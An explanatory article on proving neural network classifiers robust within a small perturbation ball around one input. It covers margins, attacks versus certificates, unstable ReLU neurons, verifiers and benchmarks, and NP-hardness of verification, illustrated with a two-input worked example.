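# Proving a neural classifier robust near a given input: why local verification is feasible, and how assumptions about the function decide the method

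## What does it mean to prove a classifier robust near one input?

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network computes a class score (many papers say logit) for every class and predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network until its predictions are right on most examples, but this doesn't guarantee correct predictions on inputs close to those examples. Networks trained only for accuracy tend to have adversarial examples, which Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe as slightly perturbed inputs that the network misclassifies with high confidence.

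Local robustness verification tries to prove that a network assigns the same class to every input within a stated distance of a chosen input. Such a proof rules out adversarial examples within that distance, but not elsewhere. Global robustness is a much stronger claim because it requires a robustness condition to hold around every input in the domain.

### The ball and the margin

The stated distance is usually measured with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm of the difference between two inputs is its largest entry in absolute value. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The perturbation ball of radius ε around an input x0 is the set of all x with ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε. Under ℓ∞, each pixel can change by up to ε independently, so the ball is a box. Under ℓ2, the squared changes can sum to at most ε², so the ball is round. The same ε therefore allows different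 perturbations under the two norms. If every pixel of a 28 × 28 image changes by 0.1, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.1 and the ℓ2 distance is 2.8. Tjeng and colleagues also restrict the ball to valid inputs, whose pixel values lie between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

The margin at x is the score of the correct class y minus the highest other score:

m(x) = f_y(x) − max over k ≠ y of f_k(x)

As long as the margin is positive, the network predicts y. Local robustness then takes the form in which Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, state it:

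the minimum of m(x) over the ball is greater than 0.

We can check whether the label changes anywhere in the ball by minimising the margin, a real-valued function. With ten classes, this splits into nine smaller problems, one for each rival class, and the smallest of the nine minima is the minimum margin. A certificate is a proof that the margin stays positive on the whole ball. A margin of exactly zero is a tie. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) counts ties as safe, which makes a difference only when the minimum is exactly zero.

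Much of the work on verification concerns ReLU networks. These alternate between affine maps (multiply by a matrix, add a constant vector) and the activation ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each ReLU is either on or off at a given input. On any set of inputs where no ReLU changes its state, the network is a single affine map, and such a set is called a linear region. The whole function is therefore piecewise linear, made of flat pieces that meet along creases.

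### A network with two inputs

Two inputs are enough to see all of this at work. Let x1 range over [0, 2] and x2 over [−1, 1], and let there be two classes, A and B, with scores ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 − x2). For an input whose correct class is A, the margin is

m(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

The given input is x0 = (1, 0.5). The first ReLU returns 1.5 there and the second 0.5, so m(x0) = 1 and the network predicts A. The lines x2 = x1 and x2 = −x1 cut the domain into three linear regions:

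| Where | State of the two ReLUs | m(x) |
|---|---|---|
| x2 between −x1 and x1 | both on | 2·x2 |
| x2 above x1 | first on, second off | x1 + x2 |
| x2 below −x1 | first off, second on | x2 − x1 |

For any positive x1, as x2 rises from −1 to 1, the margin is negative in the bottom region, equals 2·x2 in the middle region, and is positive in the top region. It is zero only at x2 = 0, so the class changes there, from B below that line to A above it.

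The true robust radius at x0 is the distance from (1, 0.5) to that line. In ℓ2 the nearest point on the line is (1, 0), at distance 0.5. The ℓ∞ distance is also 0.5, because x2 still has to fall by 0.5 however x1 changes. The two norms agree because the boundary is parallel to an axis; for a slanted boundary they would differ. The ball of radius 0.5 fits inside the domain, so the domain's edges don't affect the radius. The strict condition holds for every ε below 0.5 but fails at 0.5, because the ball then touches the line, where the margin is zero.

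We can also compute the minimum margin exactly. Raising x2 never lowers the first ReLU and never raises the second, so the margin never falls as x2 grows. Every point in the ball therefore has a margin at least as large as that of the point directly below it at x2 = 0.5 − ε. For ε up to 0.5, both ReLUs are on at that height and the margin is 2·(0.5 − ε). The minimum over the ball is therefore 1 − 2ε in either norm, which is 0.4 at ε = 0.3 and zero at ε = 0.5.

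We found this complete proof by inspecting the formula, which nobody can do for a network with a hundred thousand ReLUs. An automatic method may prove only part of the 0.5, and the fraction it proves is a fair measure of the method.

### Why a failed attack is not a proof

An attack can test robustness with relatively little computation. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a point in the ball and repeatedly steps in a direction that makes the network's answer worse, returning to the ball whenever a step leaves it. If it reaches a point with a negative margin, that point is a counterexample to robustness, and anyone can check it by running the network once. If it finds no such point, the network may still not be robust, because the attack tests only finitely many points and each run may have stopped at a local minimum of the margin that is not the global minimum.

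The two-input network gives a feel for the odds. At ε = 0.501 in the ℓ2 norm the input is no longer robust, but the part of the disc below the line x2 = 0 is a sliver of about one part in 19,000 of its area. A thousand random samples miss it about 95 times in 100. (PGD would hit it at once, since the slope at x0 points straight at the boundary. Large networks are rarely so obliging.)

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) gives an example in which the input is a handwritten eight. The network still classifies the image as an eight under the worst perturbation that PGD found, but an exact solver found a point in a corner of the ball that the network classifies as a two.

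Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) produced such cases on purpose in *SoundnessBench*. They trained 26 small networks on random synthetic data with two conflicting objectives, which were to misclassify certain points chosen in advance near the edge of the ball and to withstand PGD everywhere else. They then attacked the networks with PGD, using 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack, a bundle of several attacks. They kept only the instances where every attack failed, which left 206 planted counterexamples. On the two networks where they measured it, these points lay on average less than a thousandth of a unit from inputs that the network classifies correctly, inside balls of radius 0.5 and 0.2. The networks are artificial, so the count doesn't estimate how often ordinary training produces such hard-to-find points, but the results show that a strong attack can fail on a ball that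 contains a counterexample.

### What a verifier may answer

A verifier takes a network, an input and a radius, and returns one of three answers: proved, refuted (with a counterexample), or unknown. The field's annual competition sets a time limit for each query and, when tools disagree, requires the tool that reports a violation to prove it (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

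A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it decides every query, given enough time. Szász and colleagues use a weaker definition of completeness, which requires only that the verifier return "true" whenever the input is robust. By that definition, an attack that reports "robust" whenever it finds no counterexample is complete, because a robust input has none. The attack is still unsound, because it can miss a counterexample that exists, so its "robust" result guarantees nothing. Szász and colleagues also stress that even a sound verifier's proof is about the network as a function on real numbers, and may not hold for the program that runs on a chip, which rounds its results.

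Incomplete verifiers compute a lower bound on the margin's minimum over the ball, rather than the exact minimum. If the bound is positive, it certifies that the classifier is robust there. If it is zero or negative, either the ball contains a counterexample or the bound is too loose, and the bound does not show which. Suppose a method establishes only that the margin of the two-input network at ε = 0.3 never drops below −0.2. This bound is correct, since the true minimum is 0.4, but it is too loose to prove the network robust.

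Tjeng and colleagues explain the difference between complete and incomplete verifiers in terms of the outputs that the network can reach from the ball. A complete verifier uses exactly that set, while an incomplete one uses a larger, simpler set that contains it. They note that under a time limit, a complete verifier also resolves only a fraction of its queries, though a longer limit lets it resolve more. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that complete verifiers struggle to scale because their running time can grow exponentially, while incomplete ones lose too much precision on deep networks.

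### Certified radius and certified accuracy

The certified radius is the largest radius for which a given method finds a certificate at a given input. It belongs to the method as much as to the network. A sound method can never certify past the true radius, and a successful attack shows that the true radius is no larger than the distance the attack needed, so

certified radius ≤ true radius ≤ distance of the nearest counterexample found.

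A method that handles only one fixed ε at a time can find its certified radius by binary search. That radius can be much smaller than the radius at which an attack succeeds. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) tested incomplete methods based on linear programming on a range of networks, using ten images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The certified radii were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the radii at which PGD attacks succeeded. The ratio alone does not show how much of the gap comes from loose proofs and how much from weak attacks.

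Certified accuracy is the share of inputs in a test set that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier finds a certificate at the stated radius. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, treat it as one of two standard measures, alongside clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed inputs that the network classifies correctly. The true share of robust inputs lies between certified accuracy and the share that survives attack, and *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) aims to narrow that interval. Tjeng and colleagues closed it for one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm. They found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and a certificate for all the rest, which was the first exact figure of its kind.

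Certified accuracy describes one set of trained weights, and it can change a great deal when the same network is retrained. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed, then ran a leading verifier on 100 test images for each. Accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points across the networks, but the share of images certified robust at ε = 0.007 averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Ten seeds and one architecture are a small sample, but this spread is larger than the improvement claimed in any of the eleven certified robustness papers they surveyed.

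### Finite information about infinitely many points

Even if the margin is positive at a million sampled points in the ball, it could still be negative between them. To rule this out, a proof has to use some property of the function beyond its values at those points.

The proof for the two-input network used monotonicity. The margin never falls as x2 grows, so if it is positive at the bottom of the ball, it is positive at every point above. Troxell and colleagues built test networks whose robustness they could prove by hand, and their constructions use different properties. One again uses the monotonicity of ReLU, pairing ReLUs that receive the same signal with different constants added, so that their difference is never negative. In another, the rival scores are convex functions, which makes the margin smallest at a corner of the box. Checking the corners is therefore enough, although a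 box in d dimensions has 2^d of them. A third stacks layers that each shrink the difference between any two inputs, so a large enough margin at x0 stays positive throughout the ball.

A verifier must bound the function at infinitely many points using finite information. It therefore needs an assumption about how the function behaves between the points it has evaluated, and which proofs are possible depends on which assumption holds.

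## Why is one neighbourhood easier to check than all inputs?

Verifiers can handle much larger networks when they check a perturbation ball around one input than when they check the whole domain, even though both contain infinitely many inputs. Tjeng and colleagues ran a complete verifier on balls around single images for a network with 107,496 ReLUs, and it hit its time limit on only 0.31% of them. For global robustness, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) report in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* that earlier verifiers were limited to tens of neurons, while their own tool reaches 500 ReLUs. These tools prove different properties, so the figures don't measure a single effect. The gap has several causes, and some matter much more than others.

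### One unknown input or two

A local query fixes the input x0 and its class y, which leaves the perturbed input x as the only unknown. A single x in the ball with another class refutes the claim. Computer scientists call a claim of this kind a safety property, meaning that a single run of the program is enough to show a violation. The plainest form of global robustness leaves both inputs open:

for every x and x′ in the domain with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, the classes of x and x′ are the same.

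No single run of the network can refute robustness over all inputs, because any class is acceptable at x as long as its neighbours share it. A counterexample is a pair of nearby inputs that get different classes, which makes the claim a two-safety property. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to check such claims, in which the verifier makes two copies of the network, one for each input, and bounds the difference between their outputs.

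A global query therefore has twice as many unknowns and ReLUs as a local one. For the two-input network, a local query has two of each, while a global query has four. With ten classes, a local query compares y with the nine other classes, but a global query has no fixed y and has to cover all 45 pairs of classes. If a verifier had to try both states of every ReLU, doubling the number of ReLUs from N to 2N would square the number of combinations.

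The size of the input region also matters, separately from the number of copies of the network. For example, the claim that the score of class A never exceeds 3 anywhere in the domain involves one unknown input, so it is a safety property and needs only one copy. But a verifier still has to deal with every linear region of the network.

### The plain global definition fails for any classifier with two classes

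Suppose a classifier returns A at one input and B at another, and the domain contains the straight line between them. Divide the line into steps no longer than ε. The first point has class A and the last has class B, so at least one step must have ends with different classes. Those ends are within ε of each other, which violates the definition.

This works for every ε above zero. It applies to any neural network whose scores are continuous, since such a network has a boundary where two scores tie, and inputs on either side of the boundary can be as close together as we like. In the two-input network, (1, 0.01) belongs to A and (1, −0.01) to B. (Rounding pixel values to multiples of 1/255 helps only when ε is smaller than 1/255, and then the ball contains no other image at all.)

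The plain global question is therefore easy, because the answer is always no and any two inputs with different classes prove it. But a classifier that fails this test is not necessarily fragile. At ε = 0.1, the inputs of the two-input network that have a neighbour of the other class fill a strip of height 0.2 around the line x2 = 0, which is 10% of the domain. The other 90% are robust at that radius, yet the network fails the global definition just as a network whose classes change everywhere would. Researchers therefore verify weaker global properties, which limit how far a score can move or exclude predictions made with low confidence.

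A local query avoids the problem because it concerns a chosen input, which may lie far from any boundary.

### Covering the domain with local proofs

If one ball is easy to check, we might hope to check the whole domain by covering it with balls. Take the unit cube [0, 1]^d, which contains every image with d pixels. An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε is a box with side 2ε and volume (2ε)^d. The cube has volume 1, so a cover needs at least

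(1/(2ε))^d

balls, and a regular grid achieves this number whenever 1/(2ε) is a whole number. For ε = 0.1 the count is 5^d. That is 25 balls for two inputs and 3,125 for five, which a computer could manage. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and 5^784 is about 10^548. A larger radius doesn't rescue the idea, since at ε = 0.3 the volume bound is still about 10^174. An ℓ2 ball fits inside the ℓ∞ ball of the same radius, so a cover with ℓ2 balls needs even more of them.

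For the two-input network, whose domain has sides of length 2, such a cover is a grid of 100 balls at ε = 0.1. The 80 balls that stay clear of the line x2 = 0 have a positive margin throughout, so each gets a certificate. The other 20 touch the line and fail. The certificates show where the classifier is constant, leaving a row of uncertified balls on each side of the boundary. All 100 balls could be certified only if the classifier returned one class everywhere, because neighbouring balls share points.

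A cover could use fewer boxes by making them bigger far from any decision boundary, but bigger boxes are harder to verify.

### A small ball leaves most neurons in one state

A neuron in the first layer computes z_i(x) = w_i·x + b_i and then applies ReLU. Write a perturbed input as x0 + δ, where every entry of δ lies between −ε and ε. Then

z_i(x0 + δ) = z_i(x0) + Σ_j w_ij δ_j.

Each term of the sum is at most ε|w_ij| in absolute value. The entries of δ vary independently, so every term can reach its extreme at the same time, and the sum takes every value from −ε‖w_i‖₁ to ε‖w_i‖₁. Here ‖w_i‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The neuron keeps its on/off state on the whole ball exactly when

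|z_i(x0)| ≥ ε‖w_i‖₁.

Tjeng and colleagues call such a neuron stable. An unstable neuron is on for some inputs in the ball and off for others. (Limiting pixels to valid values can only narrow the range of z_i, so a neuron that passes the test is still stable. For an ℓ2 ball, the same test holds with the Euclidean length of w_i in place of ‖w_i‖₁.)

Each ReLU in the two-input network has weights whose absolute values sum to 2. At x0 = (1, 0.5), their inputs are 1.5 and 0.5. Dividing each input by 2 gives the ε beyond which that ReLU becomes unstable, which is 0.75 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The network is therefore a single affine function on the ball up to ε = 0.25. The margin there is 2·x2, so its minimum is 1 − 2ε, and we don't need to consider separate cases.

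At ε = 0.3 the second ReLU is unstable, so there are two cases to check. When it is on, the margin is 2·x2, which is at least 0.4 in the ball. When it is off, x2 is at least x1 and the margin is x1 + x2, which is at least 1.4. The true minimum is the smaller of the two, 0.4. The margin is linear in each case, so instability increases the number of cases without making any of them harder to check.

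The same holds for networks of any size. Within one linear region, solving a linear program gives the smallest margin over the part of an ℓ∞ ball that lies in the region. A linear program minimises a linear function under linear constraints, which solvers do quickly. *Learning to Split* (2025) gives 2^N as the maximum number of combinations of ReLU states in a network with N ReLUs. A stable neuron has only one possible state, so k unstable neurons leave at most 2^k combinations, some of which may not occur. Over its full domain, the two-input network has two unstable ReLUs and so four combinations, but only three linear regions, because both ReLUs could be off only if x1 were negative.

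One of the MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified has 4,804 ReLUs. At ε = 0.1, their verifier proved all but 121 of them stable on average, which reduces the maximum number of cases from a number with 1,447 digits to one with 37. That is still far too many to enumerate, but for over 95% of the test images the solver settled the query without splitting any ReLUs, because its existing bounds were tight enough. A small ball helps here too, since approximations of an unstable ReLU are tighter when its input has a narrower range.

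The bound 2^k is therefore an upper limit, and the actual work may be less. However, k is not guaranteed to be small, and local verification remains NP-hard in the worst case.

### Why deeper layers lose stability faster

In the first-layer test, each input moves by at most ε. A second-layer neuron receives the first layer's outputs, each of which can move by up to ε‖w_i‖₁. This exceeds ε whenever the absolute values of the weights sum to more than 1. The second layer multiplies these movements by its own weights, and later layers do the same, so ranges tend to widen with depth. A wider range is more likely to include zero.

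A verifier also has to find those ranges, and simple methods overestimate them. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example. An input t lies between 0 and 1, and two neurons compute 2 + t and 2 − t. Their sum is always 4. A method that keeps only the range of each neuron has [2, 3] and [1, 2], which gives a range of [3, 5] for the sum. If the next neuron subtracts 3.5 from the sum, its input is always 0.5, so it is always on. But its computed range is [−0.5, 1.5], so the verifier must treat this stable neuron as unstable.

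Both effects show up in the networks that Xiao and colleagues trained. In one MNIST network at ε = 0.1, their verifier found on average 61 unstable neurons out of 3,136 in the first layer (about 2%), 185 out of 1,568 in the second (about 12%) and 32 out of 100 in the third (32%). These shares count neurons removed by pruning as stable. Plain interval bounds, which propagate a separate range for each neuron, gave the same count in the first layer but overcounted by 1.7% in the second and by 120.5% in the third.

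Stability also depends on the radius ε. When Tjeng and colleagues varied ε while keeping the trained networks fixed, the number of possibly unstable neurons grew with ε in every network. In one network trained to be robust at ε = 0.1, it rose sharply just after 0.102. A local query is therefore easier when the ball is smaller, and it has no advantage over checking all inputs if the ball contains the whole domain.

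### Do unstable neurons account for the cost?

The most direct test of locality comes from Tjeng and colleagues, who removed it from one step of their verifier. The verifier normally computes each neuron's range over the ball. The altered version computed the ranges over all valid images and applied the ball's limits only when the solver began its search. Both versions used the same network and images and tried to prove the same property. The mean time per image rose from 3.52 to 57.96 seconds, excluding the initial 3,593 seconds spent computing the domain-wide ranges, which can be reused. The mean number of cases the solver explored rose from 1.91 to about 650, and 0.47% of queries ran out of time, where none had before. Even the altered version searched only inside the ball, so a query over all inputs would lose more of the benefit of locality.

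That experiment uses only one copy of the network, which suggests that the size of the region alone can explain much of the difference between local and global verification.

Tjeng and colleagues also compared networks of different sizes. These are their averages for five MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, where "certified bound" means that training minimised a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss:

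| Network | Training | ReLUs | Possibly unstable | Classes ruled out early | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 200 | PGD examples | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| One layer of 500 | Certified bound (semidefinite) | 500 | 298 | 0.0 | 312.4 |
| Small convolutional | Certified bound (linear) | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional | PGD examples | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 135.7 |
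| Large convolutional | Certified bound (linear) | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46.3 |

The total number of ReLUs is a poor predictor of verification time. The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the one with 546 unstable neurons took almost 40 times as long as the one with 121. The large convolutional network has ten times as many ReLUs as either, yet took a third as long as the slower one. The number of unstable neurons is a better predictor, but an imperfect one. The network with one layer of 500 neurons has slightly fewer unstable neurons than the large convolutional network and took nearly seven times as long. One difference is that its neuron ranges never ruled out a class before the search began, so the solver had more classes to consider.

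Comparing five networks trained by different methods can't separate these causes. Xiao and colleagues came closer by training networks in the same way except for one term in the training objective, a penalty on unstable neurons. A strong penalty led to 84% fewer unstable neurons and 65 times faster verification than no penalty, but test accuracy fell by 1.00 percentage point. With a milder penalty, unstable neurons fell from 278 to 101, average solving time fell from 6.43 to 0.49 seconds, and test accuracy fell by 0.26 percentage points.

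Solving time does not depend only on the number of unstable neurons. In Xiao and colleagues' data, setting very small weights to zero barely changed that number (505 before, 503 after) but almost halved the solving time, from 21.99 to 11.71 seconds. Fewer nonzero weights mean smaller linear programs, so each case takes less time to solve. They also report that some queries took a long time despite few unstable neurons, and they leave the reason open.

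These experiments date from 2017 and 2018, so the absolute times would differ on current hardware. A more basic weakness is that retraining changes the function as well as its unstable neurons, so the new function may be easier to verify for other reasons.

### Adding unstable neurons without changing the function

Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, remove that weakness. Their tool, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function with more unstable neurons. It rests on the identity

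ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t.

The two-input network shows how it works. At ε = 0.1 both ReLUs are stable, and x1 + x2 lies between 1.3 and 1.7. Choose a value inside this range, say 1.5, and replace ReLU(x1 + x2) with three neurons:

a = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5)
b = ReLU(1.5 − x1 − x2)
c = ReLU(a − b + 1.5)

By the identity, a − b equals x1 + x2 − 1.5, so c returns the same value as the original neuron for every input. But a and b both change state on the line x1 + x2 = 1.5, which runs through the ball. Doing the same to the other ReLU, with the value 0.5, raises the number of unstable neurons from zero to four and the maximum number of cases from 1 to 16. Only four of these cases can occur, because the two neurons in each pair are never on together, but bounding each neuron separately does not directly capture this. The margin is still 2·x2 everywhere in the ball.

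Li and Nguyen tested four leading verifiers on rewritten versions of standard benchmarks. On a set of fully connected MNIST networks, verification took over five times as long on average. On a set of convolutional networks and a set of residual networks (which have shortcut connections between layers), some instances that had taken less than 120 seconds were still unsolved after 1,200 seconds. The 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues report on included a ReluSplitter benchmark.

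Instability may not cause all of the slowdown. The rewriting adds neurons and an extra layer, and Li and Nguyen note that the scaling factors in their general construction can make some bounds less accurate. Still, the rewritten network has the same decision boundary and the same true radius at every input, so the difficulty must come from how the network represents the function. A verifier works through the network's neurons, so two networks that agree on every input can take very different amounts of time to verify.

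### What a local proof leaves out

A proof for a small ball holds only inside that ball. For the two-input network, a certificate at (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.3 covers only inputs with x2 between 0.2 and 0.8. It gives no information about robustness at (1, 0.05), which the network also assigns to A but whose true radius is only 0.05.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, explain why researchers nevertheless verify only the balls around a test set. A designer would like to know whether the network is robust in every relevant ball, but nobody has formally defined which inputs are relevant, so the test set stands in for them. They point out that this helps to compare networks but does not guarantee robustness in any other ball.

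In their measurements on MNIST, the two closest test images are 0.33 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, and most images are much further than that from their nearest neighbour. Balls of radius 0.1 overlap only if their centres are within 0.2 of each other, so 10,000 certificates at this radius would cover 10,000 separate boxes, and no image's certificate would apply to another test image. A certified accuracy of 95% therefore describes a sample of inputs. Like any test score, it may be a good estimate for new inputs from the same source, but each new input still needs its own proof.

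Proving each ball separately also repeats a lot of work. Tjeng and colleagues needed about ten hours on eight processors to check the MNIST test set for one network. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen try to share work across balls with a verifier called BaVerLy, which takes a set of balls and determines whether the network is robust in each.

Verifying several nearby images together by drawing one big box around them works badly. With centres at least 0.33 apart, the box contains many inputs that belong to none of the balls, and more neurons become unstable in it. When images were grouped by visual similarity and merged at the input in this way, verification took a long time and failed for most balls.

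BaVerLy instead merges balls partway through the network. It forms small groups of inputs that have the same class and activate similar sets of neurons. It analyses each ball separately up to an intermediate layer, where inputs of the same class tend to have more similar representations, and continues from there with one joint query. If the joint proof succeeds, every ball in the group is robust. If it fails, the solver identifies one ball that may not be robust. BaVerLy checks that ball separately and carries on with the others, reusing bounds from the failed attempt. It also adjusts group sizes according to which ones have saved time so far.

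BaVerLy gives the same answers as a complete verifier that checks the balls one at a time. On MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, it was 2.3 times as fast on average and 4.1 times as fast at best, and it cut one analysis from 24 hours to 6. An earlier technique, shared certificates, stores pieces of proofs from training images to speed up proofs for later images. It takes hours to prepare and, according to Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, works only with incomplete verifiers.

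Group verification makes it practical to check a larger test set, but a factor of four is negligible when covering all inputs would take 10^548 balls. Its proofs cover only the balls around the test inputs.

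## How hard does local verification remain in the worst case?

Many local queries on trained networks take little computation to settle. But no known algorithm is fast on every ReLU network, and there are strong reasons from complexity theory to think that no such algorithm exists.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input size. P is the class of yes/no questions that such algorithms can answer. NP is the class of yes/no questions for which every "yes" has short evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. An NP-complete question belongs to NP and is at least as hard as every other question in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete question would give one for all of NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

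The standard NP-complete problem is 3-SAT. A formula has variables that can be true or false, and a list of clauses with three terms each, such as "a or b or not c". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values to the variables makes every clause true.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete too. The problem is to decide whether any input that satisfies given linear constraints produces an output that satisfies others. For local robustness, the input constraints define the ball and the output constraint is that a rival class outscores the original one, so "yes" means that a counterexample exists. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in the proof, and showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer.

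### Turning a formula into a network

Verification is at least as hard as 3-SAT, because we can turn any 3-SAT formula into a network that is robust exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment. The network has one input per variable, each between 0 (false) and 1 (true).

The clause "a or b or not c" fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. The neuron

ReLU(c − a − b)

returns 1 there and 0 at the other seven corners of the cube. Other clauses work the same way. "Not a or not b or c", for example, becomes ReLU(a + b − c − 1).

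Inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which correspond to no assignment. Two more neurons per variable add a penalty for these:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1).

This equals x up to x = 1/2 and 1 − x from there on, so it is the distance to the nearer of 0 and 1. It is positive unless x is 0 or 1. Let P(x) be the sum of all the clause terms and all the penalties. P is never negative, and it is zero exactly at the satisfying assignments. Here are some values for the formula made of the two clauses above:

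| (a, b, c) | Penalties | First clause | Second clause | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.2, 0, 1) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows why fractions don't help. Raising a from 0 to 0.2 lowers the clause term by 0.2 but adds a penalty of 0.2. In general, suppose that a formula has no satisfying assignment and that each clause uses three different variables. Rounding every entry of an input x to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives an input that violates some clause, whose term is 1 there. Going back to x lowers that term by at most the total distance that its three variables moved, and the penalties of those variables add up to that distance. So P is at least 1 on the whole cube.

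Now let class A have the score P(x) and class B the constant score 1/2, so the margin of A is P(x) − 1/2. The minimum margin over the cube is −1/2 if the formula is satisfiable and at least 1/2 otherwise. The cube is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/2 around its centre, where every penalty is 1/2, every clause term is 0, and the network predicts A. A complete verifier that checks whether the network is robust on this ball therefore decides whether the formula is satisfiable. The network is quick to construct because it has a single hidden layer with 2v + q ReLUs for v variables and q clauses.

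This is essentially the one-layer construction of Sälzer and Lange. Their network outputs v/2 − P(x), and they ask whether the output can reach v/2. The 2026 verification competition that Ladner and colleagues describe had a benchmark called sat_relu, whose name suggests that it contains such instances.

### What the first proof missed

The proof by Katz and colleagues has an error in the penalty. To force x close to 0 or 1, they required ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), with a very small ε, to lie between 0 and ε. But the expression is 0 at x = 0.5, so that value is allowed too. An input with every entry at 0.5 passes this check and also satisfies every clause, because each clause's three terms add up to 1.5 and need only reach 1. Every formula would therefore have counted as satisfiable. Katz and colleagues later published their own repair.

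The other flaw concerned the claim that verification belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the evidence for a "yes" answer. Sälzer and Lange object that its entries are real numbers, and the proof doesn't show that any counterexample can be written in a reasonable amount of space. They instead use the on/off state of every ReLU as evidence, which takes one bit per ReLU. Once these states are fixed, the network is affine, and a linear program finds a suitable input in polynomial time. Verification therefore takes polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs, so the difficulty comes from choosing the states.

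Other restrictions help much less. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) when weights and biases take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. It also stays NP-hard when each ReLU has only one input with a nonzero weight, provided the constraints may cover several outputs.

If P and NP differ, every sound verifier that always finishes in polynomial time must answer "unknown" on some queries. A counterexample is a short proof that a network is not robust, but nobody knows a kind of short proof that exists for every robust network. Such proofs would exist only if NP equaled coNP, which most researchers doubt.

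### A small radius guarantees nothing by itself

The query above has a radius of 1/2, which would let any pixel go from mid-grey to black or white. One might hope that the realistic case, a radius of 0.01, is easier. But the radius depends on the units of the input. Let u range over the ball of radius ε around some point u0, and feed the network

x_i = 1/2 + (u_i − u0_i)/(2ε).

As u covers its small ball, x covers the whole cube. We can build this change of variables into the first layer by multiplying its weights by 1/(2ε), which is 50 at ε = 0.01, and shifting its biases. Verifying the rescaled network at radius 0.01 is therefore exactly as hard as verifying the original at radius 0.5.

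The rescaling shrinks ε by the same factor by which it increases ‖w_i‖₁, so the stability test, |z_i(x0)| ≥ ε‖w_i‖₁, gives the same result. The same neurons stay unstable, one for each variable and one for each clause. Whether a ball is small for a verifier therefore depends on its radius relative to the weights.

For a fixed network, verification is usually faster at a smaller radius. Katz and colleagues checked a network with 300 ReLUs from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. At one of their five test inputs, the proof took 14,560 seconds at radius 0.1, 1,331 seconds at 0.05 and 6 seconds at 0.01. But a smaller radius doesn't always reduce the time. At another input, the solver found a counterexample at 0.05 in 24 seconds but took 609 seconds to prove robustness at 0.025, longer than at any other radius they tried for that input.

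### Approximate answers are hard too

Even approximating the true radius can be hard, although many NP-hard problems become easy when an approximate answer is good enough. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always certify at least half of the true radius in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to the inputs.

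They measure an algorithm by the ratio of the true radius to the certified one. They prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can keep this ratio within (1 − o(1)) ln n on every network, where n is the number of neurons and o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows. At 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2, though this only indicates the scale, since the theorem concerns growth in n. Because ln n has no upper limit, no such algorithm can keep the ratio within a constant factor on every network.

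The proof starts from set cover, the problem of finding the smallest number of sets from a given collection that together contain every element. Approximating that number to within the same logarithmic factor was already known to be NP-hard. The theorem does not cover the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, and it limits only what an algorithm can guarantee for every network. The same paper introduces fast algorithms whose certified radii, on small networks, were within a factor of two to three of the exact radii.

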